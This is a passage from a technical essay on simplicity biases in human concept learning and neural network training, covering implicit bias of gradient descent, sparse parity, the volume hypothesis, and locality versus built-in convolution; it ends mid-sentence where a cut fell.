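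These are also the two rules from the medical experiment, where matching is a type II rule and switching is a type III rule. If ease of learning determines which rule people choose, they should tend to choose XOR, and a large minority did. But Feldman's participants saw every object before the test, so their results measure how well people learn and remember a rule, not which rule they would extend to new cases.

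People may not form a rule at all. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* acknowledges that most theories of concept learning at the time assumed people store examples and compare new cases with them. Such comparisons could explain some of the answers that differed from XOR. The new chart 0000 differs by one symptom from three training charts, two of which belong to B, so someone comparing it with remembered patients would probably answer B, while someone using the matching rule would answer A.

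### Simplicity depends on the language of description

The order of a rule and the length of its formula both depend on which features we start with. Suppose we add a 0 at each end of a row of bits and describe the row by marking each place where the value changes. The number of clumps is half the number of changes, so the row 0110100, which has four changes, has two clumps. With these features, "at least two clumps" has order 1, because we can check it by adding up single changes. But the fifth bit is 1 exactly when an odd number of changes come before it, so checking that bit means computing parity on five inputs, which has order 5.

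The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. The absence of a date from the usual definition of "green" does not show that it is the simpler word, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (green and blue exchanged) would need a date to define "green".

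For statement 2, this means that "people prefer simple rules" is not a definite claim until we say which language people use. Experiments can help identify that language, because different sets of basic logical operations predict different learning curves, as Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) showed in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. The six types already provide some evidence. If XOR were as basic as "and" and "or", type VI would have a formula of length 3, shorter than type III's. But people find type VI the hardest, so they do not seem to use XOR in this way.

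The features that people perceive matter too. When later experimenters used objects whose features are hard to attend to separately, type II became harder than types III, IV and V. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2010) found in *Beyond Boolean logic* that people can learn concepts that simple Boolean logic cannot express, so the language must be richer than Feldman's formulas. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's finding an important result in a restricted domain. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, predicted results for two-dimensional categories well by using the length of a category's description instead of a logical formula.

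### Inferring a rule and designing a solution

The people in these experiments may well have different preferences from engineers who design networks. They had to work out a rule from examples, while an engineer already knows the rule and chooses parts that will compute it. In Solla's contiguity experiments, for example, the hand-designed network detects the edges of clumps because its designers knew that the answer depended on the number of clumps.

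The psychological experiments also record answers, so they provide evidence about which functions people prefer but little about which implementations. The main evidence of human preference among implementations comes from the networks designers draw, which vary with the task. The clump network uses the same local detector at each position, while Minsky and Papert's parity network connects every hidden unit to every input.

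It is also unclear how many people would infer the designers' rule from Solla's 100 training rows. When students had only eight charts to learn from, 24 of the 39 who learned them perfectly did not infer the rule the experimenters had built into the task.

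## Does training prefer simple rules?

Statement 3 of the 1987 claim is that training does not arrive at the solutions people prefer. To test this for low-order solutions, we need to know which solution training produces when several fit the examples equally well. Researchers call a tendency toward one kind of solution an implicit bias, because no term in the loss expresses it.

### Which exact solution gradient descent reaches

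Linear regression is the simplest case in which one can derive the bias. The network has no hidden units and its output is the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss, each step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=\eta\sum_p (t_p-w\cdot x_p)\,x_p$$

Every step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs $x_p$. If training starts from zero and reaches an exact fit $\hat w$, then $\hat w$ is also such a sum. Any other exact fit gives the same outputs on the examples, so it equals $\hat w+v$ for some $v$ with $v\cdot x_p=0$ for every example. This $v$ is at right angles to all the training inputs and therefore to $\hat w$, so by Pythagoras' theorem

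$$\lVert\hat w+v\rVert^2=\lVert\hat w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2$$

Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the fitting solution with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector.

Suppose a linear model is trained on a single example with inputs 1 and 1 and target 1. Any weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fit it. Both weights receive the same correction at every step, so the difference between them never changes. From (0, 0), training reaches (0.5, 0.5). From (0.3, −0.1), the weights sum to 0.2, so each gains 0.4 and training reaches (0.7, 0.3). Both solutions are the nearest to their starting points, but only the first is also the smallest. They are also different functions, giving 0.5 and 0.7 for the new input (1, 0).

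The result also depends on units. If we change the first input's units so that its value doubles, the example becomes (2, 1) and training from zero reaches the weights (0.4, 0.2). In the original units, this rule multiplies the first input by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, instead of treating them equally. Which rule is "smallest" therefore depends on how we describe the inputs, much as the length of a formula does.

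Classification works differently, because the usual loss has no exact minimum. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ keeps falling as the weights grow. Once the network classifies every example correctly, the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the closest examples. It is the direction of the vector that solves

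$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_p\,w\cdot x_p\ge 1\ \text{ for every example}$$

This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the network classifies it more confidently. Eventually only the examples closest to the decision boundary affect the gradient.

The theorem requires that a linear boundary through the origin can separate the classes perfectly, that the loss is smooth and has an exponential tail, and that the learning rate is constant and small enough. Unlike in regression, the starting weights do not affect the final direction. The weights approach this direction very slowly. The distance typically shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different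 bias.

In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), they trained networks on images and saw the margin keep growing after the training error reached zero.

Whether a small norm or a wide margin leads to a low-order rule depends on how large the weights must be to represent rules of different orders.

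### How networks extend a rule to unseen inputs

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) made this connection for rules on binary inputs. The paper writes each bit as +1 or −1, so every rule is a sum of products of inputs. A rule's degree is the number of inputs in its longest product. Degree can be higher than order, because order only requires a polynomial to fall on the correct side of a threshold. The majority of three bits has order 1 but degree 3, since its exact formula is $(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)/2$.

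Suppose the target is $x_1x_2$, which is XOR in this notation, but every training example has $x_1=1$. Then $x_2$ fits the training data just as well, and so does any mixture $(1-\alpha)x_2+\alpha x_1x_2$. Abbe and colleagues call $\alpha$ the leakage. The lowest-degree fit has $\alpha=0$, so a network that learns it ignores $x_1$ and gets every input with $x_1=-1$ wrong. In less obvious cases, their criterion picks the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients on the highest-degree products, then the smallest on the next degree down, and so on.

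A random features model, whose hidden units have fixed random weights and whose output weights are trained, provably approaches a fit that uses low-degree products of the inputs wherever they suffice. When the output weights start at zero, training reaches the solution with the smallest norm, as in linear regression. A random hidden unit correlates only weakly with a product of many inputs, so to represent a product of $k$ out of $d$ inputs, the squared output weights must add up to at least the order of $d^k$. The solution with the smallest norm therefore avoids high-degree products when lower-degree ones can fit the data.

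The proof assumes a very wide hidden layer, a suitable activation function, and a rule that depends on only a few of many inputs. The bias is weaker with ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Single inputs have no advantage over pairs when the units square their weighted sum. Abbe and colleagues proved similar results for two kinds of linear network when one input never changes during training and the starting weights are small.

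They also trained several architectures on rules with 15 inputs, using all input patterns except a withheld set. In one test the target was $x_1x_2$ and the withheld patterns were those with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal to −1. The lowest-degree fit to the remaining patterns is $x_1+x_2-1$. If −1 stands for "on", this is the earlier XOR example with the pattern 1 1 missing. The fit gives −3 for that pattern, which has the same sign as OR's answer, so a network biased toward low-degree fits learns OR.

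The table includes Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. Most language models are Transformers.

| Network | How closely it follows the lowest-degree fit |
|---|---|
| Random features model | Very closely, with slight leakage at 15 inputs |
| Transformer with attention in both directions | Very closely |
| Fully connected network with four hidden layers | Only approximately, with leakage |
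| Two-layer network in the "mean-field" form, which averages its hidden units | Only approximately, with leakage |
| Transformer with one-way attention and no position labels | Closely for most placements of the relevant bits, but not all |

For the last of these, when the target was the product of the first two of 16 bits, leakage was 0.55 with the first bit fixed but close to zero with the second fixed. Adding position labels reduced the leakage from 0.55 to 0.17. Large learning rates can also increase leakage.

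The bias toward low-degree rules can disappear when every input matters. In an experiment in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a Transformer was trained to compute the AND of all its input bits, but the last five bits never changed during training. The lowest-degree rule that fits this data ignores those five bits, yet the Transformer learned the AND of all the bits. The proposed explanation is that a Transformer can compute this rule with a very short program. Abbe and colleagues consider such results boundary cases. In their test with the parity of four bits, a Transformer almost learned the full rule when there were no irrelevant inputs, but learned the lowest-degree fit when a few were added.

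A preference for low degree can still lead to a different rule from the one a person would choose. For example, the target rule might be the majority of three voters, with training examples in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. The lowest-degree fit is then $(x_1+x_2+2x_3-x_1x_3-x_2x_3)/2$, which has degree 2. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, this fit outputs +1, although the majority is −1. The fit also gives voter 3 a special role that the majority rule does not.

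The criterion also gives a prediction for the medical charts that Pavel and colleagues showed to students. The lowest-degree fit to the eight training charts is two-thirds of the switching rule plus one-third of the matching rule, so it classifies every new chart as the switching rule does. The largest group of students followed the matching rule instead. However, a trained network might not follow the prediction, because the charts have only four symptoms and the rules use most of them, and the bias is least reliable in such cases.

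### Low frequencies first

Networks with continuous inputs have a similar bias. A function can be broken down into slow waves, which give its broad shape, and fast waves, which give its fine detail. Several groups found in 2019 that networks fit the slow waves first. Barak, Edelman and colleagues cite this "spectral bias" in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), as do Abbe and colleagues, who compare frequency to the degree of a Boolean function.

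Linear models show how this can happen. Each training step multiplies the error in a component by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ measures how strongly changes in the weights affect that component. With $\eta=0.1$, a component with $\lambda=1$ loses half its error in about 7 steps, but one with $\lambda=0.01$ takes about 693. If slow waves have the larger values of $\lambda$, the network learns them first.

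This claim is about the order in which a network learns. The network also learns the fine detail if it trains for long enough on examples that determine that detail. The bias affects the final rule if training stops early or if the examples don't determine the fine detail.

More data can also shift a network from a simple rule to a complex one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating learning as compression, which favors the rule with the smallest total of the bits needed to describe it and the bits needed to correct its predictions on the data. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while a more accurate rule takes 100 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut has the smaller total below 225 examples, and the accurate rule has the smaller total above that. On a partly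 synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the same order as an ideal compressor. A network's preference for a simple rule may therefore depend as much on the size of the training set as on the network.

### Networks with random weights

A network can favour simple rules before any training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this for rules on seven bits, where there are 128 input patterns and $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible rules. They took a ten-layer network with 40 tanh units per hidden layer, drew its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded the rule it computed each time. They measured a rule's complexity by how short a compression method could make the list of its 128 answers.

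When the random weights had a standard deviation of 1 (in the paper's scaling), the probability that the network computed a given rule roughly halved with each extra bit of the rule's complexity. But the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit. The two effects nearly cancel, so the network was about equally likely to compute a rule at any level of complexity. By comparison, a rule picked uniformly from the whole list is almost certain to be complex.

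When the standard deviation was 8, the simplest rules were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average rule. But there were so many more complex rules that most random networks computed a complex one.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 patterns, from 1,000 random starts, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ rules fit the training patterns. On simple targets, networks with smaller starting weights made far fewer mistakes, and the rule they found most often was typically simpler than the target. Networks with larger starting weights typically learned rules more complex than the target. Both versions did badly on complex targets.

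The two versions differed only in the scale of their starting weights, so that scale had a large effect on which rules training found. This complicates statement 3, which describes the preference as a fixed property of training. However, the experiment does not show a preference for low order itself, because compressibility is a different measure of simplicity.

### Parity: short to state, slow to learn

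Sparse parity takes few bits to describe but is complex when measured by its order. The label is the product of $k$ hidden inputs out of $n$, again written as +1 and −1, so the rule has order $k$. The learner has to find out which inputs they are. For three inputs out of 30 there are 4,060 possibilities, so it takes about 12 bits to name the right one. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples are almost always enough to identify the rule. Ordinary algebra can then find it quickly if the labels contain no errors.

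Barak and colleagues trained 15 versions of small networks on this task, with $n$ equal to 10, 20 or 30 and $k$ equal to 2, 3 or 4. They used fresh random examples at every step. For each combination of network, $n$ and $k$, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps needed grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. In most cases the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

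The task is slow to learn because accuracy does not show which guesses are close to the rule. If the rule is $x_1x_2x_3$, then $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_4$ each agree with it on exactly half of all inputs, and so does a product that contains none of the correct variables. A guess has no correlation with the label unless it is exactly right.

Gradient descent receives only a small signal about which inputs are relevant. Barak and colleagues analysed a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, with the loss $-y\hat y$, which rewards agreement between the label $y$ and the unit's output $\hat y$. Up to sign, the slope for weight $i$ is the average of $y\,x_i$ times a factor that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The label is the product of the $k$ relevant inputs, each of which is +1 or −1, so $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k-1$ inputs if input $i$ is relevant and $k+1$ inputs if it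 is not. The unit is on when at least half the inputs are +1, which correlates only weakly with a long product. For even $k$, the slopes for relevant weights are therefore larger than those for irrelevant ones, but still only about $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, where $n$ is the total number of inputs.

With 31 inputs, the exact slope for a relevant weight is about 0.072 when $k=2$ and 0.0025 when $k=4$. Estimating the slope from one random example gives an error of about 0.7, and averaging over $m$ examples divides that error by $\sqrt{m}$. Reducing the error to the size of the slope takes about 100 examples when $k=2$ and about 80,000 when $k=4$. In general, the number of examples needed grows as $n^{k-1}$ for $n$ inputs.

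Any method that learns only from noisy averages over the examples provably needs on the order of $n^k$ such averages. People often summarise this as gradient training needing about $n^k$ steps, which is a little too simple. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the figure for ordinary fully connected networks as about $n^{k-1}$ gradient steps when $k$ is at least 2, but this is a conjecture in general and has been proved only under particular assumptions. Larger batches of examples can also replace steps. In Barak and colleagues' theorem for two-layer networks, each step uses on the order of $n^k$ examples, and the relevant inputs already stand out after one step.

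Barak and colleagues found that the weights moved steadily towards the relevant inputs while the error stayed flat. In a million runs, none succeeded near the start, whereas some random searches would have, so training is not simply a random search. Spare hidden units may help the network make this early progress. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), a network whose initial hidden units are too few or too alike can receive all-zero gradients for different parity rules, and then it cannot make progress towards any of them.

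The difficulty also depends on which examples are used. If each input is +1 more often than −1 and averages 0.5, then $x_1x_2$ has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$ alone, so a network that uses only $x_1$ is already partly right. Abbe and colleagues used this idea to train a fully connected network on the parity of all 30 inputs. They began with examples that contained at most one −1 and gradually allowed more. The network learned the rule when trained in this order, but it failed with ordinary training on as many as 100,000 examples, even though it could represent parity.

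Statement 3 is close to the reverse of the truth about order, because training often favours low-order rules more strongly than people do. For example, people find Shepard's type II rule ("$a$ and $b$ match") easier than his type IV rule ("at most one feature is on"). The gradient argument suggests that a network should learn type IV more easily, because type IV correlates with each feature separately and type II with none.

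A preference for low order also does not determine which low-order rule a network learns. In Solla's contiguity task, the intended rule has order 2 and uses only the nine pairs of neighbouring inputs. The ten inputs form 45 pairs, so a network could favour order 2 and still use the wrong pairs.

### Does the bias come from the optimiser or from volume?

The norm and margin results describe biases of the optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights. Mingard and colleagues' results with random networks suggest another source of bias. If rules that generalise well fill most of the weight space that fits the examples, almost any method of finding a fit will find one of them. This is the volume hypothesis, and Pakman and colleagues' digit-recognition experiments, described earlier, were one test of it.

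The most direct test compares a network trained by gradient descent with one found by "guess and check", which draws random weights until the network fits all the training examples. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that the two generalised about equally well. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein attributed that result to how the experiment set the starting weights and scaled the loss. In their own tests, gradient descent generalised better, and widening the network improved gradient descent but not guess and check.

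Other evidence supports the volume explanation. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) estimated volumes for a small network that had to separate points on a spiral, and found that the most common networks with no training errors were very accurate on new points. Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent on their seven-bit rules reached different functions about as often as random sampling predicts. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* describes tests in which researchers trained networks on wrong labels to produce solutions that generalise badly. These solutions occupied much smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

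Pakman and colleagues proposed that the size of the training set explains much of the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes with methods from physics, used far more and found that typical networks often did at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues covered the range in between. On pictures of clothing, gradient descent's lead over a typical network that fit the training data fell from 27.1 percentage points with 30 examples to 14.4 with 300 and 9.1 with 600. For a deeper network on handwritten digits, however, the lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. These figures may not carry over to networks whose weights can take more than two values.

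How well guess and check (drawing random networks until one fits the data) generalises also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network is a product of weight matrices. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, given that the table has low rank, meaning that a few basic rows generate all the others. Guess and check approaches perfect recovery as the number of matrices grows. As the matrices get wider, however, it becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data, even though earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small starting weights generalises well.

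A rough explanation is that each number in a product of very wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, and different numbers become nearly independent of each other, so measuring some of them reveals almost nothing about the rest. By contrast, a product of many random matrices is close to rank 1, so most random draws already have the right kind of structure. The theorem about depth covers only linear networks with a particular random distribution of weights, but together the two results rule out a single answer for all networks.

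The volume hypothesis can also correctly predict which function a network learns but be wrong about how the network implements it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), Scherlis and Belrose argue that common optimisers do not end up at points within a low-loss region in proportion to volume. They defend only a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which volume determines which region training reaches.

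*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two groups of networks that solve modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, and agree on the test inputs. One group came from sampling by volume and the other from training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. After both groups memorised some new, noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test questions right, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75%. AdamW had found the same answers as sampling by volume, but further training disrupted its weights more easily.

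## Does training discover symmetry and locality, or must they be built in?

Statement 3 of the 1987 claim also covers symmetric and local solutions. Training sometimes finds them, and several good examples come from experiments that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986.

### Symmetric solutions that training found

The best known is a network for the mirror rule, with six inputs, two hidden units and one output that turns on for symmetric strings. After 1,208 presentations of each pattern, the weights of each hidden unit followed a regular scheme. Inputs at equal distances from the middle had weights of equal size and opposite sign, and the three sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4. Apart from scale, and with the sizes in one possible order, a hidden unit then computes

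$$s=(x_1-x_6)+2(x_2-x_5)+4(x_3-x_4)$$

For a mirror-symmetric string, every bracket is zero, so $s$ is zero. For any other string, at least one bracket is 1 or −1, and $s$ cannot be zero because each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. Equal weights would fail on the string 100010, for example, because the brackets $x_1-x_6=1$ and $x_2-x_5=-1$ would cancel. With the ratio 1:2:4, they give $s=-1$.

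The other hidden unit has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it receives $-s$. Both units have a negative bias that keeps them off when $s=0$. For any other string, one of them turns on and switches the output off. Reversing a string changes $s$ to $-s$, so the two units swap roles and the output stays the same. The implementation is therefore symmetric, as the rule is, but neither is local.

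This result does not refute statement 3, which is about networks with more resources than they need, because this network has the minimum of two hidden units. With one hidden unit, the output could only rise or fall with a single weighted sum, so the network could compute only order-1 rules, and the mirror rule has order 2. The network also trained on all 64 patterns, so only one function fit the training data.

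A network for adding two two-bit numbers is a better test because it had a spare unit. The designers' solution has two hidden units, one for each carry. Training got stuck about half the time with two hidden units but always succeeded with three. Rumelhart and colleagues list the hidden values for one run with three units. One unit was on when the total was below 2, another when the total was below 4, and the third when both numbers were even. All three treat the two numbers alike, and the "below 4" unit is on exactly when the designers' higher carry is off. So training with a spare unit can produce a symmetric implementation. But Rumelhart and colleagues warn that hidden units are often hard to interpret, especially when there are more of them than the task requires.

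They also found a solution that was both symmetric and local. They trained a ring of three or five fully connected units to move a pattern two places to the left in two time steps. When they forced all the biases to be negative, the network always learned to move the pattern one place per step. It set every weight to zero except those between neighbours, so it found the local solution despite its many spare connections. Without the constraint on the biases, it sometimes produced the complement of the pattern (every bit flipped) after one step. Such a network gives the right answer only after an even number of steps.

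In 1986, Terrence Sejnowski, Paul Kienker and Geoffrey Hinton reported that the hidden units of a Boltzmann machine learned to detect the combinations of inputs needed to recognise mirror, rotational and translational symmetries. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units turn on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. It uses a different learning rule, so the result bears on the part of Denker and colleagues' claim that covers "similar learning procedures". However, a network can recognise symmetry in an input without preferring symmetric rules when others also fit.

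### Why the procedure cannot favour neighbouring inputs

For locality, there is a general argument in favour of statement 3. Hertz and colleagues observed that shuffling the positions in a row makes no difference to a fully connected network. We can make this exact. Choose one rearrangement of the pixels in an image and apply it to every training and test image. The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but the network learns them just as well:

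1. Each unit in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel. If we rearrange its starting weights in the same way as the pixels, its weighted sum for every image stays the same, and so does the network's output.
2. The errors are therefore the same too, and backpropagation gives each hidden unit the same error signal. The slope for a weight is proportional to this signal times the pixel's value, so the new slopes are the old ones rearranged.
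3. After one step of gradient descent, the weights are still a rearranged copy of the weights in the original network. This remains true after every later step, so the two networks always give the same answers.
4. If we draw the starting weights independently from one distribution, the rearranged starting weights are exactly as likely as the original ones. Over many random starts, the network therefore does equally well on shuffled and unshuffled images.

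In symbols, let $\mathcal{A}(S)(x)$ be the trained network's answer to input $x$ after training on the set $S$, and let $g$ be the rearrangement. Then

$$\mathcal{A}(gS)(gx)\overset{d}{=}\mathcal{A}(S)(x)$$

where the sign means that the two sides have the same probability distribution over random starts. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, call this property equivariance, and show that it also holds for Adam. Ordinary gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights has a stronger version, in which $g$ can also be a rotation that replaces each input with a mixture of several.

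Because of this neutrality, some simple rules take many examples to learn. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004), the label depends only on whether the first of $n$ inputs exceeds a threshold. A learner that treats all rotations alike doesn't favor a rule about one input over a rule about a mixture of inputs. Ng proved that for any such learner, some task of this kind requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to $n$. Methods designed to pick out relevant inputs need only about $\log n$ examples. This result is consistent with a bias toward low order, because a threshold on one input and a threshold on a weighted sum of many inputs both have order 1.

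Ng also tested the difference with logistic regression, a classifier without hidden units, using 100 examples and up to 1,000 inputs, of which only one mattered. With a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which treats all rotations alike, the error rapidly approached 50% as the number of irrelevant inputs grew. With a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, the irrelevant inputs had little effect on the error.

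Li and colleagues proved a similar result for a task about neighbouring pixels. Each image is a ring of $d$ pixels, all black except for two white ones. The network must decide whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Suppose that pixels 51 and 52 are black in every training image. Swapping them leaves the training set unchanged but turns the adjacent pair 50 and 51 into the separated pair 50 and 52. By the equation above, the network must be equally likely to answer "adjacent" for both test images. Since their labels differ, it can't do better than chance on such pairs.

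A fully connected network therefore needs at least $d/10$ examples to achieve an average error of at most one in four, or 100 examples for an image of 1,000 pixels. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detector at every position, can learn the rule perfectly from nine examples with 99% probability, whatever the size of the image. A wide enough fully connected network could compute the same function, so its need for more examples comes from how it learns.

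The gap can be even larger when the inputs are independent normal variables and the task is to decide which half of them has the larger sum of squares. Gradient descent on a fully connected network then needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, while a suitable convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on $d$. Li and colleagues also saw a substantial gap in practice when they labelled small colour photographs by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones with up to 10,000 units per hidden layer.

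### When the data supply the locality

The permutation argument shows that the training procedure does not favour neighbouring pixels, but the data may still indicate which pixels are neighbours. In photographs, nearby pixels tend to have similar values. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way preserves this information, because the same pairs of pixels remain similar. If a fully connected network develops local detectors on the original images, it will develop shuffled versions of them on the shuffled images.

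Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that training can discover locality. They made random images of 28 × 28 pixels by passing smooth random patterns through an S-shaped function, which gave them sharp edges. The images came in two classes, and in one class the similarity between pixels extended about twice as far as in the other. A fully connected network with 100 hidden units learned to tell the classes apart with more than 98% accuracy. About half of its hidden units had large weights only in one small region of the image, and the others had wave-like patterns across the whole image.

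To measure how local a unit is, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio of its weights:

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

This measure of concentration is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight, 1/9 if nine pixels share the weight equally, and about 0.001 if all 784 do. During training, it rose for the local units and stayed very small for the wave-like ones.

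The local units depended on relationships among more than two pixels at a time, which correlations don't capture. Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with normally distributed images that had the same correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate, but all its units had wave-like weights instead of local ones.

In experiments with one-dimensional images, the local units together covered the whole row, as a convolutional layer does, when there were enough of them. Their weights also had nearly the same shape as the detectors of a convolutional network trained on the same task. But this took a lot of data, with ten million training examples for rows of only 100 pixels.

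Later theory explains how a small lead at one position can grow into a local detector. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, studied a single ReLU unit trained to output 0 for one class and 1 for the other. For large images, its weights $w$ change early in training according to

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi(a)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w,\qquad a=\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w\cdot\Sigma_1 w}}$$

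Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, $\tau$ sets the speed of learning, and $a$ lists how strongly each pixel correlates with the unit's weighted sum in class 1. The last term limits the size of the weights. The shape of the weights depends on $\varphi$, which acts on each entry of $a$ separately. If $\varphi$ grows faster than linearly, the most strongly correlated pixels gain disproportionately, and the weights around them form a peak. If $\varphi$ grows linearly or more slowly, the weights spread out into waves.

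The form of $\varphi$ depends on the distribution of values at a single pixel. Lufkin and colleagues conclude that a local detector will emerge in large images under four conditions:

- The dependence between pixels fades with distance.
- Shifting an image, with pixels that leave one end returning at the other, does not change its probability.
- Reversing the sign of every pixel does not change its probability either.
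- The excess kurtosis of each pixel, $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]^2-3$, is sufficiently negative.

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and positive when extreme values are common. Its minimum is −2, which occurs when a pixel has two equally likely values, such as black and white. In simulations with 30 random starts per setting, the participation ratio was close to 1 when excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. The starting weights had very little effect on how local the unit became, but they affected where its peak appeared. The equation predicted the peak's exact position in 26 of 28 runs on black-and-white data.

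Whether learning produces local detectors depends on the data, the network and the learning procedure. Lufkin and colleagues simulated three cases from a family of distributions called elliptical, in which dependence between pixels did not fade with distance, and the unit learned waves in all three. Networks with ten hidden units mostly followed the theory, but when every layer was trainable, some units stayed wave-like even at an excess kurtosis of −1.17. Independent component analysis, which searches for features whose values are far from normally distributed, found local detectors at an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where the theory predicts that a trained network would not.

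All these experiments used synthetic data. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure by themselves on standard image-classification tasks, although researchers have obtained some by pruning weights or adding special penalties, and have copied convolutional solutions into dense networks. Solla's contiguity task had two-valued inputs, which favour local detectors, but its short rows and small training set were also far from the theory's conditions. So for locality, statement 3 seems right for the small networks of 1987 but does not hold in general.

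### Building in a preference

Designers can build in a preference for chosen symmetries (Statement 5). Convolution does this for shifts and also builds in locality. Each hidden unit receives a small window of the image, and units at different positions share one set of weights. The table lists the number of adjustable parameters for a 16 × 16 image and a layer of 144 hidden units, one for each position of a 5 × 5 window.

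| Design of the layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit receives all 256 pixels | 36,864 | 144 | 37,008 |
| Every unit has its own 5 × 5 window | 3,600 | 144 | 3,744 |
| All units share the weights of one window | 25 | 1 | 26 |

The small windows provide locality, and sharing weights across them provides symmetry. The hand-designed solution for counting clumps also uses small windows with shared weights. Its edge detector needs only three parameters (two weights and a threshold), however long the row is.

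Rumelhart and colleagues had already used this design in 1986. Their network had to distinguish a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any position and any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a 3 × 3 window, and all the hidden units used the same weights. To keep the weights identical, the program summed the delta rule's weight changes across all positions and applied the total to every unit.

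The constraints narrowed the possible solutions, but different runs still produced different detectors. Some responded to the protruding stem of the T, as a person might. In the most common solution, each hidden unit was on unless its window touched the letter. A T touches 21 windows and a C touches 20, so the network could tell them apart by the number of units that were off.

Bell Labs soon applied convolution to reading handwritten digits from the US mail. John Denker, Richard Howard and Lawrence Jackel, who had co-written the 1987 paper, also co-wrote *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). Its network learned from 7,291 training images of 16 × 16 pixels. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) describes how a single unit with a small window scans the whole image. The group had previously chosen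 the first layers' weights by hand, but now training set all the weights, within the limits of the architecture. Part of the justification came from the 1987 paper's argument that fewer free parameters mean lower entropy, and so a better chance of generalising correctly.

A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, which means that shifting the input shifts the layer's values by the same amount. (Here the word describes a layer, while Li and colleagues use it for a whole training procedure.) Adding up the values over all positions then gives a result that stays the same when the input shifts, except for effects at the edges. Designers can do the same for other transformations. If $g$ is a transformation and $\Phi$ is the layer, the requirement is

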